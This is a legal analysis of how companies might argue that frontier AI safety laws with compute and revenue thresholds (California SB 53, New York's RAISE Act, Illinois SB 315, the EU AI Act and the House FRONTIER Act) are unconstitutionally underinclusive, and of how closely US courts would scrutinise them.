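# Underinclusiveness challenges to frontier AI rules with thresholds and exemptions

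## What an underinclusiveness challenge argues

A law is underinclusive when it leaves out people or things that cause the harm it exists to prevent. The term is from American constitutional law, where someone challenging a statute can use its gaps as evidence against it. Courts in the European Union examine similar gaps under other names.

The objection applies to AI because governments have written laws that cover only some of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all impose duties on developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each law sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing or a company's revenue, below which some or all of those duties don't apply. Complying costs money, and violations carry penalties. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and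 report critical safety incidents, and a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A company that has to comply while a rival with an equally capable model does not has reason to complain, and an underinclusiveness challenge turns that complaint into a legal argument.

### From a gap to a legal defect

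In an underinclusiveness challenge, the challenger argues that the government restricted too little. Most challengers to a regulation argue instead that the government went too far and that a milder rule would have worked. Coenen (2017), in *More Restrictive Alternatives*, collected cases in which challengers faulted American governments for restricting too little, and illustrated the logic with an imaginary city that bans outdoor political rallies to keep its streets quiet but allows sports rallies. If sports crowds cause more disorder than political ones, the city will have trouble defending the ban as a measure for peace and quiet, even if no milder ban would work as well.

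The argument against an AI law has the same steps. The government imposes a duty and names the harm that the duty should prevent. The challenger points to someone outside the rule who can cause that harm, and shows that the risk is comparable, meaning that it is of the same kind and similar in size when measured against the law's stated aim. From this gap, the challenger may infer that the duty is unnecessary, that the government's stated aim is not its real one, or that the government is favouring whoever it left out. A challenger can plead all three at once, but they are separate inferences, and evidence that proves one may not support another.

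### Two models on either side of a line

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. It needs one technical term, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text): about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So

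training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a state requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan and follow it. The stated aim is to stop models from helping people build biological weapons. Company A trains a model with one trillion parameters on about 18.3 trillion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Company B trains a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens that it has chosen more carefully, which takes 0.9 × 10^26. In testing, the two models are equally capable and equally useful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The law covers A and exempts B, although A used only about 22 percent more computing.

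Gaps can also come from an exemption, a provision that removes a use, sector, developer or type of release from a rule that would otherwise apply. Suppose B also crossed the threshold, but the state exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. B is now outside the law because of how it released its model. A's complaint is much the same as before, but the state's answer will differ, because an exemption usually reflects a decision to spare somebody, while a threshold is a rough measure of danger.

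### Unnecessary, insincere or unfair

On necessity, A would say that if the state can tolerate B's model running without a safety plan, it can tolerate A's doing the same. Coenen quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote that a gap may show that the government's interest "isn't very important". A can add that anyone whom its safeguards turn away can use B's model instead, so the duty burdens A and prevents little harm.

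A must show with technical evidence how much of the danger lies outside the law; motives are irrelevant. Comparing a single pair of models shows very little, because any numerical threshold will have nearly identical cases on either side. Suppose that twelve models on the market could give serious help with a weapon. If eleven are above the threshold, the law covers most of the danger and B is an edge case. If only two are above it, the state will struggle to explain what it gains by burdening those two. The kind of harm also matters. Someone seeking help with a weapon can switch from a regulated model to an exempt one, so misuse can continue despite the law. But a duty that prevents an accident caused by A's own model does some good whatever B does.

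The sincerity argument accuses the state of not caring much about biological weapons and of having a real purpose it would rather not defend in court, such as punishing a company whose politics it dislikes. Coenen explains that when the government does less than a true commitment to its stated aim would require, some other aim may lie behind the law. A gap alone is weak evidence of this, because many gaps have innocent explanations. The evidence is stronger when the law spares the more dangerous party, as it would if B's model were better at weapons work than A's. Statements by legislators would also support the accusation, as would exemptions that match one company's business suspiciously well.

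A can argue favouritism without showing bad faith. Legislators may have been sincere about biological weapons and still have treated A worse than B for no adequate reason. Coenen calls this the equality-based argument. It applies where the law already disfavours the kind of distinction the government drew, for example between speakers on different subjects, and where a rule without that distinction would serve the aim as well. A must prove both that B is comparable and that a court should be suspicious of the distinction. The second is hard to prove because legislatures routinely sort businesses by size and output, and American courts rarely object.

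Coenen's distinction between sincerity and equality matters when the broader law, the one that also covers B, would itself be unconstitutional. A's equality argument then fails, because the state had no lawful way to treat the two companies alike. But Coenen concludes that the sincerity argument can sometimes survive, even though it relies on an alternative that no legislature could validly enact.

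If A wins, a court may strike down the duty, but a legislature can often cure unequal treatment by extending the burden to everyone, which lawyers call "leveling down". A would then have to write a safety plan as before, and so would B. For a company that mainly wants to be rid of the duty, the argument about necessity is more useful, because it challenges the reason for having the duty at all.

### The drafter's bind

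The opposite defect is overinclusiveness, where a rule covers people or things that do not cause the harm. Coenen cites Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, who defined both ideas precisely in 1949. In their definitions, T is the trait the law uses to pick its targets, and M is the mischief it aims at. A law is underinclusive when everything with T also has M, but some things with M lack T. It is overinclusive when some things with T lack M.

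A compute threshold is likely to be both underinclusive and overinclusive, because T is a number of operations, M is a dangerous ability, and the two are only roughly correlated. If a Company C in the same example spends 1.5 × 10^26 operations on a badly designed model that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, the law applies to C even though its model lacks the dangerous ability, and it still doesn't apply to B.

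If the state lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in response to A's lawsuit, the law would cover B. It would also cover every other model between the old threshold and the new one, including weak models and those of small firms, and each newly covered company could complain that the law is too broad. A capable model at 4.9 × 10^25 would now be just below the threshold, as B was before. Raising the threshold to 1.2 × 10^26 instead would exempt A and B, which are both dangerous, and still cover C. As long as the computing used to train a model doesn't reliably match how dangerous it is, no threshold can remove both the complaint that the law covers too little and the complaint that it covers too much.

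Underinclusiveness challenges can encourage governments to restrict more. William Rehnquist objected to this incentive in his dissent in a 1980 Supreme Court case about picketing, writing that under the majority's approach a state "would fare better by adopting more restrictive means". If courts applied the underinclusiveness argument without limit, the only acceptable law would be one under which nobody may do anything anywhere, a conclusion Coenen calls bizarre. Courts therefore need a way to decide which gaps a government may leave.

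### Ordinary reasons for leaving things out

The simplest reason for a threshold is that covering more models would achieve little. If models far below the threshold cannot help with a weapon, requiring a safety plan for each of them would add paperwork without reducing that risk.

A legislature may also reasonably prefer a compute threshold, though crude, because it is easier to administer. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records of hardware and running time. Dangerous capabilities can be found only by testing, which is expensive and open to dispute. Covering too many developers can also defeat the rule's purpose, because a small staff that receives thousands of safety plans may overlook the few that matter.

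A state may also have reasons to be lenient toward some developers. A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large company, and the state may want to protect competition, academic research or the free release of software. Legislatures like to start with the most pressing part of a problem and address the rest once they have seen how the first law works.

Coenen sorts a government's possible answers in much this way and notes that their strength often depends on which attack they respond to. If the state answers with lenience, saying openly that it exempted B to help small firms, its honest explanation for the gap weakens the charge of insincerity. But it also confirms that it favoured B on purpose, so it must now defend that choice on its merits. It has also shown that it will accept some risk of biological weapons to help small firms, which A will cite when arguing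 that the duty cannot be so necessary. Ease of administration is a safer answer because it explains the line without suggesting that B's risk is tolerable. But a judge reviewing the law strictly may reply that convenience is a poor reason to burden one company's rights and spare another's.

### How closely a court looks

In the United States, the success of an underinclusiveness challenge depends a good deal on the level of review, which determines how closely a law's coverage must fit its aim (its "tailoring").

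Rational-basis review is the most lenient standard. A law survives if it is "a sane way to achieve any conceivable legitimate interest" (Beery 2019). Gaps in a law's coverage seldom matter under this standard. The Supreme Court has said that a legislature may address a problem one step at a time, and Coenen largely assumes that pointing out gaps will not change the result.

Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important interest and fit that interest reasonably closely. According to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court and Equal Protection*, the law must significantly further the interest, but the tailoring "need not be ideally narrow". In free speech cases, the law must also not burden much more speech than necessary.

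Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) notes that laws rarely survive this test. An unexplained gap in the law's coverage weakens the government's case most under this standard.

When a government compels a company to publish information about its products, Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, it regulates the company's speech, which brings in the First Amendment. Courts normally review ordinary business regulation leniently, and an AI safety law might look like that kind of regulation. But because of the First Amendment, a duty to publish a safety plan can face a stricter test than a duty to secure servers.

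EU law applies a single proportionality test rather than tiers of scrutiny. A measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome for those it affects. Gaps in a rule matter to suitability, because EU courts accept a measure as suitable only if it pursues its aim in a consistent and systematic manner. This consistency requirement overlaps heavily with the American arguments about necessity and sincerity. Favouritism falls under the principle of equal treatment, which requires comparable situations to be treated alike and different situations differently, unless there is an objective justification.

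### No ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an underinclusiveness challenge to a frontier safety law. News coverage mentions no lawsuit against SB 53, although most of its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. It also mentions none against the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

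The closest case concerns another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and according to Swift (2026), the suit is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. In March, a district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

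xAI's main objections in that case are to compelled speech, lost trade secrets and vague drafting, rather than to gaps in the law. AB 2013 exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but it has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight releases. The case matters here because the level of review is in dispute. The district judge applied intermediate scrutiny, xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants something more lenient than either. A broad ruling for xAI could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. If the Ninth Circuit chooses strict scrutiny for disclosure duties of this kind, the thresholds and exemptions in those laws will need a much better defence than the argument that legislatures may regulate one step at a time, which is enough under lenient review.

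## List what current AI laws leave out

The American frontier laws leave out much the same things because their drafters copied from one another. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million, and the main frontier bill in the House starts from the same compute threshold. They also define the harm they target in nearly the same words. An underinclusiveness argument that works against California's law should therefore work against the others with small changes. The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold, and regulators can depart from it.

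### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have applied to models that took 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. It would also have covered versions of those models that someone else had spent $10 million or more modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, a way to shut the whole system down, and outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

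Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. He also made the opposite complaint, that the bill held large systems to strict standards even for basic functions.

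A company challenging SB 53 would quote this message because Newsom's objection applies to that law at least as well as to the old bill. He signed SB 53 exactly one year after the message, and it uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue threshold. A challenger normally has to prove, against the state's denials, that exempt models could be as dangerous as regulated ones, but the governor had already accepted that possibility in an official document. His statement helps most with the argument about necessity.

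Newsom's veto message is weaker evidence than it first appears. He was making a prediction, and he named no small model that was dangerous in 2024. His message addressed a different bill with much heavier duties, and it is not a finding by the legislature that later passed SB 53. It also does little to support a charge of insincerity, since a governor who rejects a bill because it is poorly matched to the danger seems to take the danger seriously.

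### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to recommend a better approach. In their June 2025 report, which a challenger would also quote, they endorsed the view that "a single threshold metric is inadequate for governance". They urged lawmakers to provide ways to update the threshold numbers and, if necessary, replace the metric.

SB 53 was supposed to carry out the report's recommendations. In early July 2025, the bill covered anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of income. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". At that stage, the bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, within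 limits. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the only remedy was a report to the legislature proposing what to do.

By September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the independent audits planned for 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power over the definition. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes these changes to "opposition concerns" and justifies the two tiers by saying that better-resourced companies should bear the stricter duties.

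Neither explanation is about danger. A developer with $600 million in revenue can more easily pay for compliance than one with $400 million, but nothing in the analysis suggests that its models are riskier. This missing link to risk is no obstacle under rational-basis review, but under a stricter test the state would need to explain why ability to pay should decide who discloses a risk of mass death.

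### What SB 53 covers now

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further training that adjusts a finished model. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

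A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The tiers differ in more than their listed duties, because the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law but isn't subject to those penalties.

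Several of SB 53's limits come from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

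The enacted wording covers only a "single incident", while the July version also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". A string of cyberattacks costing $2 billion in total, with none above $1 billion, could have qualified under the July version but probably doesn't under the enacted one, unless a court treats the whole string as one incident.

The definition then excludes risks from:

- information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model;
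- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

A separate section says that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

The exclusion for public information is easy to defend. The expert group had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what older technology such as search engines already allows. If a library book gives the same instructions, the model adds little. Harm that a model did not materially contribute to is also outside the problem the law addresses.

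The exclusion for the federal government is harder to explain by risk, since a model is no safer when a federal agency runs it. The exclusion probably exists because a state has little power to regulate federal operations. For similar reasons, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

SB 53 can exclude specialized models, the kind Newsom worried about, regardless of their size. Under the law, a frontier model must be a "foundation model", which is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences to design proteins would probably not meet that definition, however much computing its training used.

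The legislature knew that it was leaving risks out. It wrote in its findings that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that new legislation may be needed then. These findings are more useful to a challenger than the veto message, because they are part of the act. But they also support California's best answer, that it saw the gap and chose to deal with the most pressing part first. Once a model below the threshold can do what worried legislators in 2025, the second finding implies that the reason for leaving it out no longer holds.

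The act's whistleblower provisions are broader, protecting employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The act therefore treats a model under the threshold as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but only if its developer has also trained a model above it.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year to keep them current, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour numerical thresholds, and they give California an official reason to use compute even if it doesn't match danger exactly.

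But the department can only recommend, and the legislature must pass any change. The main concern in Reason Foundation's otherwise favourable commentary, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, is that as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will become a less accurate measure of the ability it was meant to capture. If the department recommends a lower threshold and legislators do nothing, a challenger will have a state agency's report as evidence.

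### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Hochul wrote at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", the National Law Review reported.

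Uniformity is a sensible reason for New York to match California's threshold, but it does not explain why that threshold is right, so New York's defence of its threshold depends largely on California's. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's findings but omits the ones about sparing smaller companies and about future risks from behind the frontier. New York therefore avoids California's concession but also loses the clearest stated reason for the threshold.

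The amendments created a new gap by removing knowledge distillation from the definition. The earlier version also covered some distilled models, which a developer makes by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. A distilled model now counts only if its developer uses more than 10^26 operations to train it, and distillation is meant to avoid needing that much compute. A challenger could argue that New York had identified a specific danger below the threshold and then stopped regulating it.

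New York's act also has two exemptions that California's lacks. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to New York research institutions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists both exemptions in the amended act. The bill's findings include no reason for them, although protecting research is an obvious one.

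The university exemption matters only if a university trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which few could afford. A company would therefore struggle to show that the exemption leaves much present danger unregulated. The company would have a stronger argument about the exemption's wording, which covers institutions "in New York state" but not a university elsewhere doing identical research. The act also defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental body, which leaves out government agencies that train their own models.

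Illinois has the narrowest coverage of the three. SB 315 applies only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds, as the law firm Akerman explained before the governor signed it. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to publish a basic report in California or New York but has no duties under SB 315. The law is stricter for the companies it covers, because from 2028 they must hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance.

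Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, presented it as a stopgap because Congress had failed to act. In Akerman's view, the drafters kept it modest to avoid constitutional and political trouble. But each company they left out makes the law harder to challenge as vague or burdensome and easier to challenge as underinclusive. Illinois has since enacted the law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

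### The bill in the House

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal framework, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. It would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes two tiers of requirements in the draft. All frontier developers would publish reports and disclose critical incidents, and large developers would also publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside verifiers.

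On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and by spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Licensed verifiers would also judge whether very large developers' safety measures were adequate.

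Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $200 million last year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. California and New York would place it in their lighter tier, and Illinois would not cover it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer and would have to pay for audits. A challenger to a state law could cite the bill as proof that lawmakers had a better measure than annual revenue for identifying who builds powerful models, although a bill that hasn't passed is modest evidence.

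Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who updates the thresholds must set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account more efficient algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill allows the official only to raise it. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

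The sponsors say they want a narrow bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin said that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares start-ups. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

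The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

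### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates all general-purpose models to some extent and adds heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Act's recitals describe training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities.

The threshold creates only a presumption, which the European Commission can override for individual models in either direction. The developer of a model above 10^25 can argue that, in exceptional cases such as its own, the model's particular characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as presenting systemic risks if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers factors such as the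 size of the data set, test results and the number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

Under a rule like this, the regulator in the earlier example could designate Company B's model even though it fell just short of the threshold. No American law discussed here gives a regulator that power. The Commission's power to designate models makes it harder to argue that the EU rule ignores comparable risks, but it also lets a challenger ask why the Commission has not designated a particular model.

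The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the recitals explain that national security remains the responsibility of the member states. This exclusion depends on the use, so a company that also sells the same system to civilian customers is still covered for that business. The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, with the stated aims of supporting innovation and respecting scientific freedom. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

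In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay and simplify other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk systems, and it did not change the 10^25 presumption. Parliament and the member states took up the package in 2026, so anyone drafting a challenge should check the wording in force.

### Open-weight models

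SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, though people often assume that frontier laws do. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open-weight release well. New York's law uses the same definition and also has no open-weight exemption. Akerman's account of SB 315 mentions no such exemption. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of model weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

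The EU exempts some open-weight developers from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The reasons given in the recitals are that open-source software contributes to research and innovation and is transparent. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models have the same duties as closed ones.

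A company that wants to challenge an open-weight exemption will therefore find little to challenge in the frontier laws. (A 2025 US export rule did exempt published weights, but it imposed no safety framework.) The laws' treatment of models modified after release is a more useful target. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A person who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training has used far fewer, and seems to be outside the law. SB 1047 would have covered such modifications if they cost $10 million or more, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

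### How many developers the laws cover

Akerman estimates that SB 315's combined thresholds cover "perhaps a dozen companies", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California and New York use the same two thresholds for their heavier tier, so that tier should cover a similar number, and their lighter tier could cover more developers. JD Supra, a legal publisher, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, but one company may train several of them.

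| Law | Trigger | Main exclusions | Official reason for the line | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution; conflicting federal contracts | Track the frontier without burdening smaller companies | About a dozen in the heavier tier, inferred from Illinois |
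| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same risk exclusions; academic research at New York universities; Empire AI | Match California | About a dozen in the heavier tier, inferred from Illinois |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations and above $500 million yearly revenue | Same risk exclusions; all smaller developers | Stopgap until Congress acts (a reason for the law as a whole) | Perhaps a dozen, according to Akerman |
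| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Presumption above 10^25 operations; Commission can designate others | Exclusively military, defence or security uses; scientific research | Compute approximates capability | No official total in the Act; probably more than at 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, not law) | More than 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Same risk exclusions as California | Focus on the largest developers and spare start-ups | A "handful", according to its sponsors |

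## Decide how closely a US court will examine the gaps

A frontier AI law usually contains several duties, and a US court may review each one under a different standard. The government might have to defend a $500 million revenue threshold in detail when the threshold determines who must publish a safety framework, but hardly at all when it determines who must secure a server. A challenger should therefore decide which duty it wants struck down before deciding which gap to challenge.

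Frontier laws can require a developer to publish documents such as safety frameworks, report incidents to the state, test and secure its models, or withhold a model from release. The state laws enacted so far rely mostly on publishing and reporting. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes the tests and security measures in that framework binding, though the law does not prescribe particular tests. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited some releases outright. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly forced two released models off the market.

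### Duties to publish

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to a law that tells a company what to say, because such a law regulates speech by its content. They can use one of two more lenient tests if the required statement counts as commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale, such as advertising.

The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, comes from a 1980 case about a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. As Sokhansanj and Arnold set it out, a court asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the rule directly advances that interest, and whether the rule is more extensive than necessary. Gaps matter mainly to the second question. If most of the danger comes from exempt models, the state will have trouble showing that the rule directly advances its interest.

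*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under the test from this case, a government may require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosure if it reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. In a footnote, the Court rejected the lawyer's argument that Ohio's disclosure rule was underinclusive, saying that governments may generally "attack problems piecemeal" unless the right at stake is so fundamental that strict scrutiny applies. If a court reviews a publication duty under *Zauderer*, an argument about gaps in the rule therefore has little chance of succeeding.

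In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder for governments to rely on. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was controversial. It also objected to the law's exemptions for other clinics. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual disclosures about commercial products. California would rely on that statement in defending SB 53, since a report on an AI model describes the company's own product.

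The Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal over SB 53 from a federal trial court, applied strict scrutiny to two other California disclosure laws in 2024. The same three judges decided both cases within three weeks of each other.

The California law challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (9th Cir. 2024) required social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, while conceding that the reports did not easily fit the usual definition of commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports probably compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024)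 quotes the court's reasoning that a company's beliefs about speech do not become commercial merely because it writes them into a policy. The court suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define each one.

The judges faulted California for demanding too much, so the ruling is not a precedent for attacking revenue thresholds, though it helps a challenger with the earlier question of which test applies. They also left open whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and how they enforce them. A developer's description of safety procedures it already follows looks more like that kind of disclosure.

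The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the frontier laws. A California law on children's privacy required businesses to assess each online product that children were likely to use against eight factors related to harm, document the risks, and write a timed plan to reduce them before children gained access. California argued that the reports were incidental to its rules on data collection, but the judges disagreed because businesses had "to opine on potential harm to children". The judges classed those opinions as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, according to Goldman (2024) in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*.

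A company attacking SB 53 would say that its safety framework requirement does the same thing as the children's law, because a developer must identify catastrophic risks and explain how it will reduce them. California could answer that the children's law made businesses judge whether other people's speech was harmful and pushed them to suppress it, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That difference seems real, but the Ninth Circuit has not limited its scepticism to disputes about speech or politics. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe cases in which courts struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could say that experts also disagree about whether its models could help cause mass deaths.

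SB 53 requires both factual disclosures and disclosures that involve judgment. The basic report that every frontier developer must publish consists mostly of plain facts about a model, such as the languages it supports, which suits review under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*. The framework and the summaries of risk assessments require judgment, and only large developers must publish them. The revenue threshold, which California justified by ability to pay rather than by danger, therefore determines who owes the duties most likely to face strict scrutiny. A challenger would do better to attack that threshold than to contest who must publish the basic report.

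A court will most likely review the factual report under *Central Hudson* or a more lenient test. The trial judge in xAI's suit over AB 2013 chose *Central Hudson*, partly because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. For frameworks, strict scrutiny is a serious possibility in the Ninth Circuit. Appeals over New York's law would go to the Second Circuit, which has read *Zauderer* more generously. In 2009 it upheld New York City's rule requiring restaurants to post calorie counts, although the rule covered only chains with at least 15 outlets. The same revenue threshold could therefore be vulnerable in California but safe in New York.

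### Reports that only the state receives

The First Amendment still applies when a report goes to the government instead of being published. Business2Community reported that the court in *NetChoice* rejected California's argument that confidential reports were not compelled speech. A report's content matters more than whether it is published. An incident report describes an event, such as a theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and needs less opinion than a forecast of harm.

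The *NetChoice* judges also distinguished laws in which compelled speech is "plainly incidental" to a regulation of conduct. Safety rules of this kind require employers to report workplace injuries and airlines to report accidents, and courts rarely treat those reports as a free speech problem. California could defend incident reports the same way for large developers, which must follow their safety frameworks. The defence is harder for smaller frontier developers, because SB 53 makes them report incidents but imposes few rules on their conduct that the reports could support. The summaries that large developers send the state about risks from internal use require more judgment and look more like the reports in *NetChoice*.

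### Whether a model is speech

A duty to test a model, secure it or keep it off the market does not obviously compel speech. Whether it restricts speech depends on whether training or distributing a model is protected expression, and legal scholars disagree about that.

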